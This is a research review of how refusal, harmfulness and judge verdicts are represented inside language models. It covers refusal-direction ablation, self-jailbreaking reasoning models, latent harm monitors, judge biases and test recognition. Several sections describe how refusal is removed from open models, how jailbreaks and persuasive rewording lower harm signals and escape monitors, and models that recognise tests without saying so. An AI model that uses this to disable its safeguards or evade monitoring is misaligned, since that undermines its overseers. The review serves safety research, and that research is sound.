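Adding a vector pushes any request by a fixed amount, while removal can only take out what is already there, so a direction can cause refusals when added but eliminate few of them when removed. Every one of the 11 directions could make Gemma refuse, but removing any one of them eliminated no more than about 14% of its refusals on the pooled test. Some other single directions, estimated from different examples, eliminated around 80%. Joad and colleagues attribute the larger effect to mixing examples from all 11 categories. Their detailed results don't really support that explanation, since mixed directions eliminated fewer than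 half of the refusals on average in each of the three models. As in the replications of the original study, much seems to depend on how well one estimates the direction.

Two other studies support the distinction between kinds of refusal. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that one direction can suppress refusals of harmful requests, but removing the directions found for those refusals has little effect on refusals in general. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) studied mistaken refusals of harmless tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, such as declining to translate a sentence because it mentions violence. Removing the general refusal direction reduced refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%, but had less effect on the mistaken ones. The average direction for mistaken refusals had a cosine similarity of only 0.41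 with the general one, and the direction varied between tasks.

### Same refusal, different reasons

The steered models did differ in how they refused. Joad and colleagues asked them how to steal money from an old lady. A model steered along the direction for requests that treat it as a person replied that it was an AI and not capable of stealing. Steering along the direction for incomplete requests made it say that it didn't understand the question, and the safety directions led to answers about law and morality. A judge model sorted 25 refusals for each direction. In Gemma, all refusals along the "treats the model as a person" direction cited the model's limitations, but in Llama and Qwen the corresponding direction most often produced safety language.

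*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found a similar pattern with two directions, one for questions the model can't answer and one for unsafe requests. Both generally increased refusals, though the size of the increase varied between model families. The part specific to each direction shifted the model's stated reason for refusing, towards ignorance for the first direction and safety for the second.

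*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) split Gemma 2 9B's refusal direction into two components. Amplifying the features behind the first component made the model refuse 8 of 50 harmless questions and produced safety language. Amplifying those behind the second made it refuse 7 of 50 and produced deflections about the model itself. Random features of equal size caused no refusals in 150 attempts. The effects are small, and only the first component's influence on compliance was statistically distinguishable from zero. The evidence that reasons for refusal can vary separately is therefore reasonable, but strongest for safety refusals and uneven across models.

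### A shared core with specialised features

To explain why distinct directions have such similar effects, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which for Gemma had 16,384 features per layer. For each category, they ranked the features by how much more often they were active on refused requests than on harmless requests that the model answered, and kept the top 1,000. In the three layers they examined, 878, 893 and 882 features appeared in the lists for all 11 categories.

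They call this overlap a shared core. They also found features specific to certain categories, such as harassment, requests to transcribe audio, or demands for exact predictions. On this account, each refusal direction is a different mixture of largely the same features. Steering along any of these directions activates the core and makes the model refuse, while the specialised features influence how the refusal is worded.

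Interventions support part of this account. Averaging ten top features for a category gave a direction that increased refusal and over-refusal much as before, while random sets of ten features had much weaker and less regular effects. Directions rebuilt from refusal features also closely matched the original directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.97.

The size of the core is less certain. Ten of the 11 categories used the same pool of harmless requests for comparison, which could make their lists look similar even if the refusals had less in common. Most of the 1,000 features on each list were also never tested individually for a causal effect. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that many features made up the refusal direction in a small model, but only one produced its causal effect, by writing the word that opens a refusal. The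 core of nearly 900 features could likewise contain only a few that cause refusal.

### One large direction and several smaller ones

In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied how safety training changes a model's activations. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests disguised in various ways, and fitted a linear map from its activations before training to its activations afterwards. They split the change into perpendicular components and ordered them by size.

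With ordinary fine-tuning, one component was enough to explain the change in each of the first ten layers. The number of components needed peaked around layer 20 and returned to one at the last layer. With preference optimisation, the number kept rising towards the last layer, so this measure of dimension depends on the training method.

The largest component predicted refusals well in the later layers, and removing it left the trained model unable to refuse. Several smaller components responded to how a request was presented. One responded to words such as "imagine" and "fictional" and tended to weaken the largest component in a later layer. Another responded to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-play attacks, and tended to strengthen the largest component. Removing a third made the model stop refusing one family of disguised requests, but it still refused others.

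This fits a single decision with several inputs better than several independent decisions. Pan and colleagues also infer that safety training partly teaches a model to recognise the surface patterns of known attacks, which would leave it less prepared for new wordings. However, Meta had already trained the model to refuse, and the method only detects what the additional training changed, so it would miss any safety feature that was already in place.

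### How many directions must an edit change?

Changing one direction was usually enough to stop most refusals of harmful requests in the models tested in the 2024 study and by Wollschläger and colleagues. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, found exceptions among the Qwen 3 reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. Removing one direction stopped most refusals in the smallest model and about half in the next smallest. The 8-billion-parameter model withstood most attacks until Winninger had removed three directions, and the 14-billion-parameter model withstood more than 80% of attacks even with five directions removed. Removing up to ten random directions had no effect on these two models.

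Size alone can't be the reason, since removing one direction from Qwen 2.5 14B gave an attack success rate of 76% in Wollschläger and colleagues' tests. Training reasoning models may have distributed refusal more widely. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) traces nearly one-dimensional refusal to a lack of variety in the training data. But the single directions may also have been poor estimates. In the 8-billion-parameter model, different methods of finding one direction gave success rates from 2% to 23%. Winninger considers measurement the study's main problem, because a judge model's scores can change with its instructions.

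The extra directions also did not fully qualify as refusal directions. The first direction caused refusals when added. The second did so for some requests but soon reduced the output to nonsense, and the others had no clear effect. An edit may therefore have to remove three directions even when only one passes both tests. Similarly, a model may have a five-dimensional cone of refusal directions, any one of which is enough.

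### Why more dimensions do not mean more robustness

Whether having many refusal dimensions makes a model safer depends on how they combine, since an attacker may not have to defeat each one separately. Suppose two models represent harmless requests as (0, 0) and harmful ones as (2, 2). Model A refuses when the sum of the coordinates exceeds 3, and Model B refuses when either coordinate exceeds 1. Refusal is two-dimensional in both. Setting one coordinate to zero leaves a sum of 2 in Model A, so it complies, but Model B still refuses because the other coordinate is still 2.

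A cone is closer to Model A. If every direction in it can switch off refusal, a larger cone contains more directions that an attacker can use and a defender must protect. If a defence blocked only the difference-in-means direction, an attacker could still use the others.

Removing a single direction can disable even Model B. Harmful requests raise both of its coordinates together, so removing the diagonal direction takes (2, 2) to (0, 0). Redundant copies protect against a single-direction edit only if they vary separately from one request to the next. Someone who can remove one direction from an open model can usually remove several, which is still a small change to an activation with thousands of dimensions. Qwen 3 8B kept its score on a general-knowledge test after Winninger removed several directions, but the 14-billion-parameter model lost some accuracy.

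Having many kinds of refusal does not protect a model either. An edited model that still declines to transcribe audio is no less useful to someone who wants instructions for a weapon. In Maskey and colleagues' experiments, the refusals that best survived the removal of the general direction were the mistaken ones, which developers would have preferred to remove.

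## Does a model that stops refusing still judge the request harmful?

Arditi and colleagues stopped 13 models from refusing by removing a single direction, but they left open what that direction represents. If it represents harm, a model without it can no longer tell a dangerous request from an ordinary one. If it represents only the decision to decline, the model may still recognize the danger and answer anyway, and a monitor could then detect that judgment even though the model no longer acts on it. Researchers have measured the judgment by asking the model whether a request is harmful and by reading the activation's position along a harmfulness direction, but the two measurements don't always agree.

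### Where the two signals appear

Chat software wraps each request in a template, so a few fixed tokens follow the user's last word before the model starts its reply. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at the last token of the request and the last token of the template. The model has read the whole request at both points. They chose these positions because models refused much less when the template's closing tokens were missing, which suggested that the decision to refuse forms at those closing tokens.

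A model usually refuses harmful requests and accepts harmless ones, so the informative cases are its mistakes, when it accepts a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations for refused harmful requests and, separately, for accepted harmless ones, then checked which average the mistakes were closer to. At the end of the request, accepted harmful requests were closer to the harmful average, and refused harmless requests were closer to the harmless average. At the end of the chat template, the pattern reversed, and the activations grouped by whether the model was about to accept or refuse.

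Difference-in-means gives a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. Zhao and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two directions in Llama 2. The harmfulness direction also varied more across risk categories than the refusal direction did.

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, checked this separation in 15 open models, using requests on which two models disagree. Suppose that models A and B each have a harm score read from their activations. On the requests that only one of them refuses, let $\pi_{AB}$ be the probability that A's score is higher for a request A refused than for one A answered, and let $\pi_{BA}$ be the same for B. The test statistic is

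$$\Pi_{AB} = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1$$

If both scores reflect the same judgment of each request, they cannot match both models' behaviour, so a probability of 0.7 for A implies 0.3 for B and the statistic is zero. If each score follows its own model's decision, both probabilities are high and the statistic is positive. The median statistic was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 at the end of the template. For comparison, a score taken directly from each model's probability of opening with a refusal reached 0.45. The score at the end of the request therefore depends little on whether that particular model is about to refuse, although the test can't rule out that it reflects an inclination to refuse that all the models share.

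### Asking the model about harm

Steering harmless requests along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made the models refuse, so refusals alone don't show how the two directions differ. Zhao and colleagues therefore appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Models normally answer "No" for a harmless request. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Subtracting the harmfulness direction from harmful requests changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No".

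A toy model shows how refusal could change while the judgment of harm stays the same. Suppose the model computes a harm score h, sets a refusal score r to h − 1, and refuses when r is positive. If someone asks whether the request is harmful, it answers "Certainly" when h exceeds 1. For a harmless request with h = 0, adding 2 to h makes the model refuse and answer "Certainly", whereas adding 2 to r makes it refuse without changing its answer.

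The experiment supports the claim about the harmfulness direction better than the one about the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction can't simply be promoting the word "Certainly", because it makes the model refuse when the question is absent. But "No" can also express a refusal, so the refusal direction may keep the answer to harmless requests at "No" just by pushing the model towards negative words. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, adding this direction to a harmful request also produces "No", where the correct answer is "Certainly". The unchanged "No" for harmless requests is therefore weak evidence that the model's judgment stayed the same. In the forum discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader raised a related point, and the researchers agreed that the refusal direction may work in a shallow way, by eliciting words that express refusal.

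The result has also replicated only in part. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that steering along a harmfulness direction flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5 14B and 23% in Llama 3.1 8B. A stricter test on Llama compared the harmfulness direction with a random vector of the same length. In that test, the harmfulness direction flipped no replies and pushed them towards "safe", so this replication provides causal evidence only for Qwen.

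### What survives the removal of refusal

The models in those experiments could still refuse. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) compares ordinary chat models from four families with public versions that lost that ability when the refusal direction was deleted from their weights. Most of the models were small, with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. A direction fitted on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests separated the two classes about equally well before and after the edit. AUROC, the probability that a harmful request scores higher than a harmless one, averaged 0.982 across all the models and changed by at most 0.003 after the edit.

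This shows that harmfulness can still be read from the edited models, but not that the models use that information. Base models, which had not had chat or safety training, scored almost as well, so the signal doesn't depend on having learned to refuse. The signal may also partly reflect wording. Before Llorente-Saguer stripped the final punctuation from the requests, a classifier that checked only that punctuation could separate the harmful source from the harmless one almost perfectly. The tests also used cleanly written, undisguised English requests.

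Reblitz-Richardson tested behaviour instead, asking models to judge whether actions were right or wrong. Removing the refusal direction from OLMo-3 7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, lowered its refusal rate from 25% to zero but barely changed its moral judgments (scores of 0.73 and 0.75). In Llama 3.1 8B, the same kind of edit reduced accuracy from 0.75 to 0.60, while removing random directions left it at about 0.75. Moral judgment is broader than recognising a harmful request, but the Llama result shows that an edit aimed at refusal can also damage a model's judgment.

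OLMo-3's refusals may draw less on moral information than Llama's do. Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of the activations between matched requests that led to opposite judgments. In OLMo-3, a swap limited to 16 moral directions reproduced 66% of the full effect on moral judgment but only 24% of the effect on refusal. In Llama, a similar swap reproduced 79% of the effect on moral judgment and 85% of the effect on refusal. If Llama's refusals and moral judgments depend on the same information, that could explain why an edit to one disturbs the other. But the OLMo-3 comparison used only 42 pairs of requests, and a related measure of the gap was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

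### Reasoning models that talk themselves into complying

A model can stop refusing requests it still recognizes as harmful even when nobody edits its activations. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) studied reasoning models that developers had trained on harmless mathematics, science or programming problems. These models gave harmful answers to 60 to 95% of the requests on a standard test, compared with under 5% for the models they were built from. In 20 to 60% of those cases, the model's chain of thought included an innocent reason for the request that the user had never given. For example, the model might assume that someone asking how to steal credit card details was testing a shop's security.

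When Yong and Bach asked the same models to classify the requests, the models labelled 95 to 99% of them unsafe. Every request was harmful, so the test didn't measure whether the models would also recognise harmless ones. In more than 85% of the chains of thought that contained such excuses, the model also correctly described the request as harmful or illegal.

The results from internal measurements are less clear. Yong and Bach computed a compliance direction by contrasting helpful answers with refusals, and a perceived-harmfulness direction by contrasting answers that call a request unsafe with answers that call it safe. They then measured how the activations of one 7-billion-parameter model moved as it wrote each sentence.

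| Sentence in the chain of thought | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies an innocent reason | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Rewritten without one | −0.2 | +0.1 |

The figures are averages over 102 examples. The reasoning before each sentence was identical in both conditions, so the excuse probably caused the change. Steering the model back along the perceived-harmfulness direction after an excuse also restored many refusals.

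A model can label a request unsafe when asked to classify it, yet represent it as less harmful by the time it answers. The classification question probably avoids this shift because it doesn't lead the model to generate justifications for complying. A monitor that reads the activations before the reasoning begins may therefore detect harm that it would miss later.

### When the required answer leaves no room for refusal

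The required answer format can also affect whether a model refuses. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They asked each question with and without the answer options. On questions that Llama usually refused in open form, the probability that its reply would begin like a refusal fell from about 0.5 to 0.05 when it had to answer with a single letter. Llama answered these questions about as accurately as the others, so a good score on such a test is weak evidence of whether a model would refuse in ordinary use.

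The refusal signal inside the model also fell. In Llama, the cosine between the activations and the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12 for the open questions and about 0.035 for the multiple-choice versions, close to the 0.03 of harmless questions. Epifantsev and colleagues then disabled ten attention heads (components that move information between tokens), chosen because they promoted the answer letters. The probability of a refusal rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05, while disabling random heads had almost no effect. The increase is small, and it didn't appear in Qwen3.

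Epifantsev and colleagues did not measure a harmfulness direction, so their results can't show whether the models still judged the questions harmful. But the results do affect how to interpret the earlier tests, because both the "Certainly" or "No" question and the safe-or-unsafe question require a short answer, which may itself suppress refusal. This helps an experimenter isolate a model's judgment, but it also means that a correct label is poor evidence that the model will refuse the request.

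### When the harm signal moves too

Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness signal stays mostly intact under certain jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's refusals) and after fine-tuning that teaches models to accept harmful instructions. But *HARC* (2026), a paper on safety training, reports that jailbreaks suppress both the harmfulness and refusal signals before the model begins its answer, and proposes coupling the two for that reason. In all 15 models that Mishra and colleagues tested, wrapping a harmful request in a persuasive argument made the harmfulness reading at the end of the request less accurate.

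Even steering for a harmless purpose can shift the harmfulness signal. In *Steering Externalities* (2026), steering a model to be more compliant or to write in JSON moved about 60% of harmful prompts to the side of a boundary where harmless ones normally lie. Part of such a shift may occur simply because steering by $\alpha\mathbf{v}$ changes a linear probe's score by $\alpha\,\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}$ for every prompt. The score can therefore cross the boundary even if the model would still call the request harmful when asked, so experimenters have to ask the model as well.

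A more radical objection, raised on AI safety research forums, is that the refusal direction tracks grammar instead of danger. The evidence comes from sentences that differ only in whether one word is dangerous or harmless, written either as instructions or as statements. Their position along a supposed refusal direction depended much more on the grammatical form than on the dangerous word. But that direction came from pairs of refusing and complying phrases, not from requests, and the analysis didn't test whether moving activations along it changed refusals. The result therefore doesn't overturn the removal and addition experiments, but it suggests that a supposed harmfulness direction may be detecting grammar instead of harm, just as it may be detecting topic.

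### Using the harm signal as a monitor

Zhao and colleagues turned the harmfulness signal into a detector called Latent Guard, which compares the activation at the end of a request with the averages for harmful and harmless requests. They report that it performed as well as or better than Llama Guard 3 8B, a dedicated guard model. On persuasive jailbreaks of Qwen2, Latent Guard correctly flagged 75% of the prompts, while Llama Guard 3 flagged 17.8%. These prompts were all harmful, so a detector that flags more requests of every kind, including harmless ones, would also score higher.

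Mishra and colleagues removed that advantage by setting each detector to flag the same share of harmless prompts as the model refused, typically about 4.5%. They tested the detectors on harmful requests reworded to look harmless, and vice versa.

| Method | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|
| Latent Guard, read at the end of the request | 23% |
| The model's own refusals | 32% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40% |
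| Latent Guard's method, read at the end of the template | 44% |

The last version caught the most, but it mostly followed the model's decision to refuse, so a change that disabled refusal would probably weaken it too. Mishra and colleagues found no layer at either position where Latent Guard's reading was both independent of that decision and better than the model's refusals. The version that should keep working when refusal is disabled was the weaker detector on these prompts.

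A detector also has to keep working after the model changes. In the models that Llorente-Saguer tested, harmfulness directions fitted before refusal was removed worked almost as well afterwards, as measured by AUROC. Ordinary chat training was more disruptive in one case. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a direction fitted on the base version of Gemma 3 caught only 17.5% of harmful requests in the chat version, while a newly fitted direction caught 75.1%. The information was still in the activations, but along a different direction. A developer who retrains or edits a model should therefore retest its harm monitor on the new version, including on requests that the old version refused and the new one accepts.

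## Which other safety judgments can one direction change?

Refusal is the best-studied case, but models make other judgments that matter for safety. Developers use judge models to rank other models and to reward them during training, so a judge's errors can spread to the models it helps train. A chat model may also tell a safety test from ordinary use, and if it behaves better when it detects a test, the test's results would be misleading. Researchers have steered both kinds of judgment, with less complete results than for refusal.

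### Judges that compare two answers

A judge that compares two answers should respond to their quality, but their order and length also affect its verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram looked for the sources of these biases inside 41 open judges. They trained probes to predict properties such as length and used each probe's weights as a direction. Steering along these directions flipped the verdict in about 67% of cases.

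That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because an edit that made the judge choose at random between two answers would flip about half of its verdicts. Mukherjee and Sitaram's summary of their interventions gives a random control for another experiment but not for this one, so some of the flips may be due to general disruption.

Their evidence on the biases themselves is stronger. Removing the length direction changed their measure of length bias from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight preference for shorter answers, but didn't make the judges more accurate. Switching off the attention heads that contributed most to position bias reduced it by 33 to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. Heads chosen on one benchmark reduced the bias by 51% on others.

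Mukherjee and Sitaram also measured where in the network the verdict forms. They used patching, which replaces the activation at one layer with the activation from a contrasting input, and checked whether the verdict changed. The earliest layer at which patching reliably changed the verdict was a median of 58% of the way through the network. They then tried to read the verdict by applying the model's own output layer to the intermediate activations, but this did not give the final verdict until 91% of the way through. Patching worked at an earlier layer than this reading method in 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements.

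A middle layer can apparently hold the decisive information in a form that later layers use but the output layer can't yet decode. An edit could therefore change the verdict at a layer where this method can't yet detect it. The 58% figure is approximate because it comes from a grid of ten depths and a small sample for each judge. It also doesn't show that a single direction carries the verdict, because patching replaces the whole activation.

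### What a wrong verdict leaves out

A judge can give the wrong verdict even when its activations contain enough information for the right one. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested 50 judges on the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, where the worse answer looks better on the surface. Even when averaged over both orders of the answers, the verdicts agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time, which is worse than chance. A probe trained on the judges' activations agreed with the labels 84.6% of the time.

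Much of this gap could come from length. On this benchmark, always choosing the shorter answer is right 79.9% of the time, and a probe could learn that rule without learning anything about quality. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore removed the influence of nine surface features, including length and position, before training the probe. Its accuracy fell to 68.6%, while a probe trained on shuffled labels scored 50.7%. Roughly half of the probe's advantage over chance therefore remained after this control, and some of that could come from surface features they did not measure.

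Across eight benchmarks, a simpler probe beat the judges' verdicts by an average of 11.7 percentage points. The gain was largest where length alone predicted the human label well, and only about two points on JudgeBench, where length barely predicts the label. This suggests that probes help mainly when a surface feature misleads the judge.

Mukherjee and Sitaram tested this explanation on two benchmarks in Indian languages, where judges score one answer at a time against a rubric. Differences in length or position between two answers can't affect these scores, so the researchers predicted, correctly, that the probe would bring no gain. But this is a weak test, because the judges may have been unable to evaluate these texts, leaving nothing for a probe to recover. The judges' scores had almost no correlation with human scores on either benchmark (−0.006 and 0.013), and neither did the probe's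 (0.017 and −0.053).

### Cues that change a score

Judges that score a single answer have biases too. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) added seven kinds of cue to answers without changing their factual content. The cues included a claim about which model wrote the answer, the opinions of earlier reviewers, an academic citation and the author's social group. Seven judges then scored the answers from 1 to 10.

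Unfavourable cues lowered the average score by 0.36 to 0.94 points, depending on the judge, while favourable ones had much smaller effects. The strongest cue was a note that most reviewers had disliked the answer, which lowered the score by 1.56 points with Llama 3.1 8B. A note that most reviewers had liked the answer also lowered the score, by about half a point.

Xu and colleagues analysed the internal activations of three open judges (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B). They compared activations for the same answer with and without a cue, using pairs in which the cue had clearly changed the score, and estimated a direction for each kind of bias. They then tested the directions for three of the unfavourable cues by steering. Adding the direction to the activations for an answer without the cue lowered its score much as the cue would have. Subtracting it when the cue was present brought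 the score back close to the original. At least 93% of the outputs were still valid scores, so the steering had not simply broken the judge.

Xu and colleagues report that random directions of equal length had at most a tenth of the effect. When they used the direction for one bias in place of the direction for another, it was 2 to 2.5 times weaker than the right direction but 2.8 to 4.5 times stronger than a random one. These ratios imply that the right direction was about 6 to 11 times as strong as a random one, so "at most a tenth" may slightly overstate the difference. The effect is still clearly specific to the direction, but only partly specific to the type of bias. The directions probably share a component that lowers scores in general, much as the different refusal directions have largely the same effect on whether a model refuses.

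Xu and colleagues estimate that each type of bias occupies three to five dimensions in a late layer of Llama 3.1 8B, but they steered only along the main one. Two families of methods for finding that direction gave vectors with cosine similarities of 0.55 to 0.65, which is far above chance but well below the 1.0 of identical directions.

They claim only that the direction is sufficient to control biased scoring, not that the judge normally uses it to produce a biased score. Restoring a score by subtraction isn't evidence for the stronger claim. Suppose a judge's score is $6 - a - b$, where $a$ and $b$ are numbers in its activation that both start at 0. An unfavourable cue raises $b$ to 2, so the score falls from 6 to 4. Subtracting 2 from $a$ brings the score back to 6, although the cue never affected $a$.

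### Correcting one bias can damage good verdicts

Some judges also favour their own answers. In *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), researchers tried to remove this self-preference by steering. Three of the four vectors flipped 97% of the verdicts they had classified as biased. A prompt that reminded the judge of the bias flipped none of them, and fine-tuning flipped 49%.

The vectors flipped 97% of the biased verdicts, but they also changed many verdicts in which the judge had preferred its own answer for good reason. A vector that always pushed the judge away from its own answers would have similar effects, so the 97% flip rate alone doesn't show that the vectors isolate the bias.

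It is also unclear how many of the original verdicts reflected self-preference. A weak judge makes mistakes on difficult questions, and some of these will favour its own answers by accident. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) controls for this by comparing each judge with other models of similar ability. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the control reduced measured self-preference by 98.76% on average. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, seven of 11 models still showed a statistically significant preference for their own answers. The bias is therefore real in some settings, but a vector built from uncorrected examples may partly represent the judge's uncertainty.

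### Steering fails across answer formats

A model can give inconsistent judgments when only the required answer format changes. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Gemma 3 12B compared two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake. The model rated their similarity 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

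Feldhus and colleagues first identified the components that contribute most to a model's judgments. At each component, they averaged the difference between activations for items that deserved high and low ratings in one task. They then added the resulting vectors while the model performed another task. The table gives the average rating, on a scale of 1 to 5, before and after steering. In the first case, the vectors came from grammar judgments and the model was rating logical consistency. In the second, both tasks concerned sentence similarity, but the vectors came from yes-or-no answers.

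| Judge | From grammar to logic, both rated 1–5 | From yes/no to 1–5, both about similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.75 → 4.94 | 2.86 → 2.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.32 → 4.98 | 3.04 → 3.47 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.27 → 4.21 | 3.40 → 2.74 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.87 → 4.96 | 2.94 → 3.01 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.36 → 4.94 | 3.71 → 3.70 |

In four of the five judges, steering with vectors from an unrelated subject raised the average rating almost to the maximum. These judges gave top ratings even to statements that contradicted each other. When the subject stayed the same but the format changed, the vectors had no consistent effect, and in two judges they lowered the ratings by more than half a point.

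The random control gave an unusual result. In Gemma 3 12B, vectors from the logic task raised the average similarity rating from 3.44 to 4.61. Ten sets of random vectors of equal length all *lowered* it, to between 1.80 and 2.21. General disruption evidently makes this judge harsher, so it can't explain the increase. But it could easily explain a decrease, and anyone who claims to have found a direction that lowers ratings needs to show that it does more than random ones. (Xu and colleagues' directions passed that test, at strengths that left the judge's output mostly intact.)

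These results also involve more than one edit, because Feldhus and colleagues added a vector at every component they had identified. In a separate experiment on Gemma 3 12B, they changed a single learned dimension of one attention head. This moved the average rating by 0.42 points in one pair of tasks and 0.49 in another, while changing random dimensions moved it by less than 0.01. The effect was highly specific to the learned dimension, but much too small to overturn most ratings.

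To explain the failure across formats, Feldhus and colleagues propose that a model computes a general judgment in its middle and late layers, and that separate components then convert it into a rating or a label. They tested this by copying the full activations of the shared components from a prompt that called for five stars into a prompt that called for a negative label. If these components carry the judgment, the label should become positive.

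Copying the activations changed Qwen2.5 7B's label in at least 99% of cases on four of the five tasks. It changed Gemma 3 27B's label in 96.8% of cases on sentence similarity but in no more than 5.3% on any other task, and Llama 3.1 8B's in no more than 25% on any task. Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to the conversion stage, partly because steering still worked at the same components, but they acknowledge that the copied activations might instead be specific to the rating format in those cases. Under either explanation, a direction that controls a judge's ratings may not control its yes-or-no answers, so tests in one format are poor evidence about the other.

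### Predicting which verdicts will change

Knowing that a verdict is unstable can be useful even if nobody can correct it. When a judge compares two answers, developers often check for position bias by swapping the answers and asking again, which doubles the number of judgments. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) tested whether a probe could predict from the first run alone which verdicts would change.

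Four small judges, three from the Qwen3 family and Llama 3.1 8B, compared 534 pairs of answers from JudgeBench. Swapping the order of the answers changed which one the judge preferred in 31 to 50% of pairs. Repeating 100 of the comparisons in the same order changed no verdicts, so ordinary randomness was not the cause. The judges were also less accurate on the pairs where swapping changed their preference. In the first run, they agreed with the benchmark's reference answer on 47 to 51% of those pairs, compared with 60 to 69% of the others.

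The probe read the activation just before the judge gave its verdict. Its AUROC, for which 0.5 is chance, ranged from 0.621 for Llama to 0.850 for Qwen3 8B. This was 0.062 to 0.113 higher than the AUROC of a predictor based on the judge's stated confidence, the probabilities of the two verdicts, the lengths of the answers and the judge's first choice. On MT-Bench, a different set of comparisons, the probe reached 0.685 to 0.853 without further training.

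For the better judges, such a probe could help developers choose which comparisons to run twice. An AUROC of 0.621 is too low for the probe to replace the second run, and Shaik and colleagues did not measure how many judgments the method would save. They also did not edit the activations, so they show only that instability can be read from them.

Xu and colleagues, who had already steered along related directions, built a similar predictor for scores. It used an activation's position along the bias directions to predict whether a cue would lower the score by at least one point. Its AUROC was 0.82 on three benchmarks that they had not used in training, compared with about 0.63 for a language model that saw only the text. A more flexible predictor with additional features did better on familiar benchmarks but dropped to 0.75 on the new ones. The position along a few directions seems to generalise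 better than more detailed information about the activations.

### Recognising a test

Safety tests are informative only if models behave in them as they would in ordinary use. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, and the term does not imply that the model is conscious. Researchers usually measure it by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about tests, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the earlier Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned tests spontaneously in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

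In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied this gap in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They used difference-in-means to compute a direction from 16 pairs of prompts, each pair presenting the same task once as ordinary use and once as an evaluation. At the best layer, position along this direction distinguished benchmark questions from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model.

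The models rarely mentioned tests, however. A judge model rated each answer to a set of benchmark questions from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (adapting strategically to the test), and at least 93.9% of each model's answers scored 0. The correlation between this score and the position along the direction stayed below 0.19 at every layer, and in four of the six models it was no higher than for random directions. These low correlations are only limited evidence that the direction is separate from test awareness, because every prompt came from a benchmark and nearly every answer scored 0, which left little variation for any direction to predict.

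Steering gives better evidence that a model's representations can influence what it writes. Heidari and colleagues steered four of the models towards "evaluation". The average score rose by about 1.5 points in Qwen3 8B, 0.7 in Olmo3 7B and 0.2 in Olmo3 32B. In Qwen3 32B the effect was irregular, and some settings produced empty answers. Steering the other way did not consistently lower the score, but the score was already close to zero.

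This experiment measures what models write about tests, not whether they behave differently when tested. Donnelly and colleagues report that earlier studies of behaviour disagree. In one, steering models' awareness of tests changed their safety-relevant behaviour, but how much it changed, and which way, varied between models. In another, adding or removing remarks about tests in a model's reasoning had at most a small effect on its answers. So a direction could change how often a model mentions tests while leaving its behaviour almost unchanged.

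### Prompts against vectors

To study how a model recognizes tests without saying so, Donnelly and colleagues trained one to mark its answers with a visible sign. They trained Qwen3.5 27B on invented documents about a family of models that add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe they are being tested. Further training discouraged the model from discussing tests in its reasoning. The researchers used the sign to label each answer and compared two ways of changing it, a statement in the system prompt and steering at six layers. The table gives the percentage of answers with the sign.

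| Requests | No change | Told "evaluation" | Steered to "evaluation" | Told "not an evaluation" | Told "deployment" | Steered to "deployment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0 | 94.3 | 40.8 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 0.2 |
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 99.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 0.5 | 97.9 | 79.1 |
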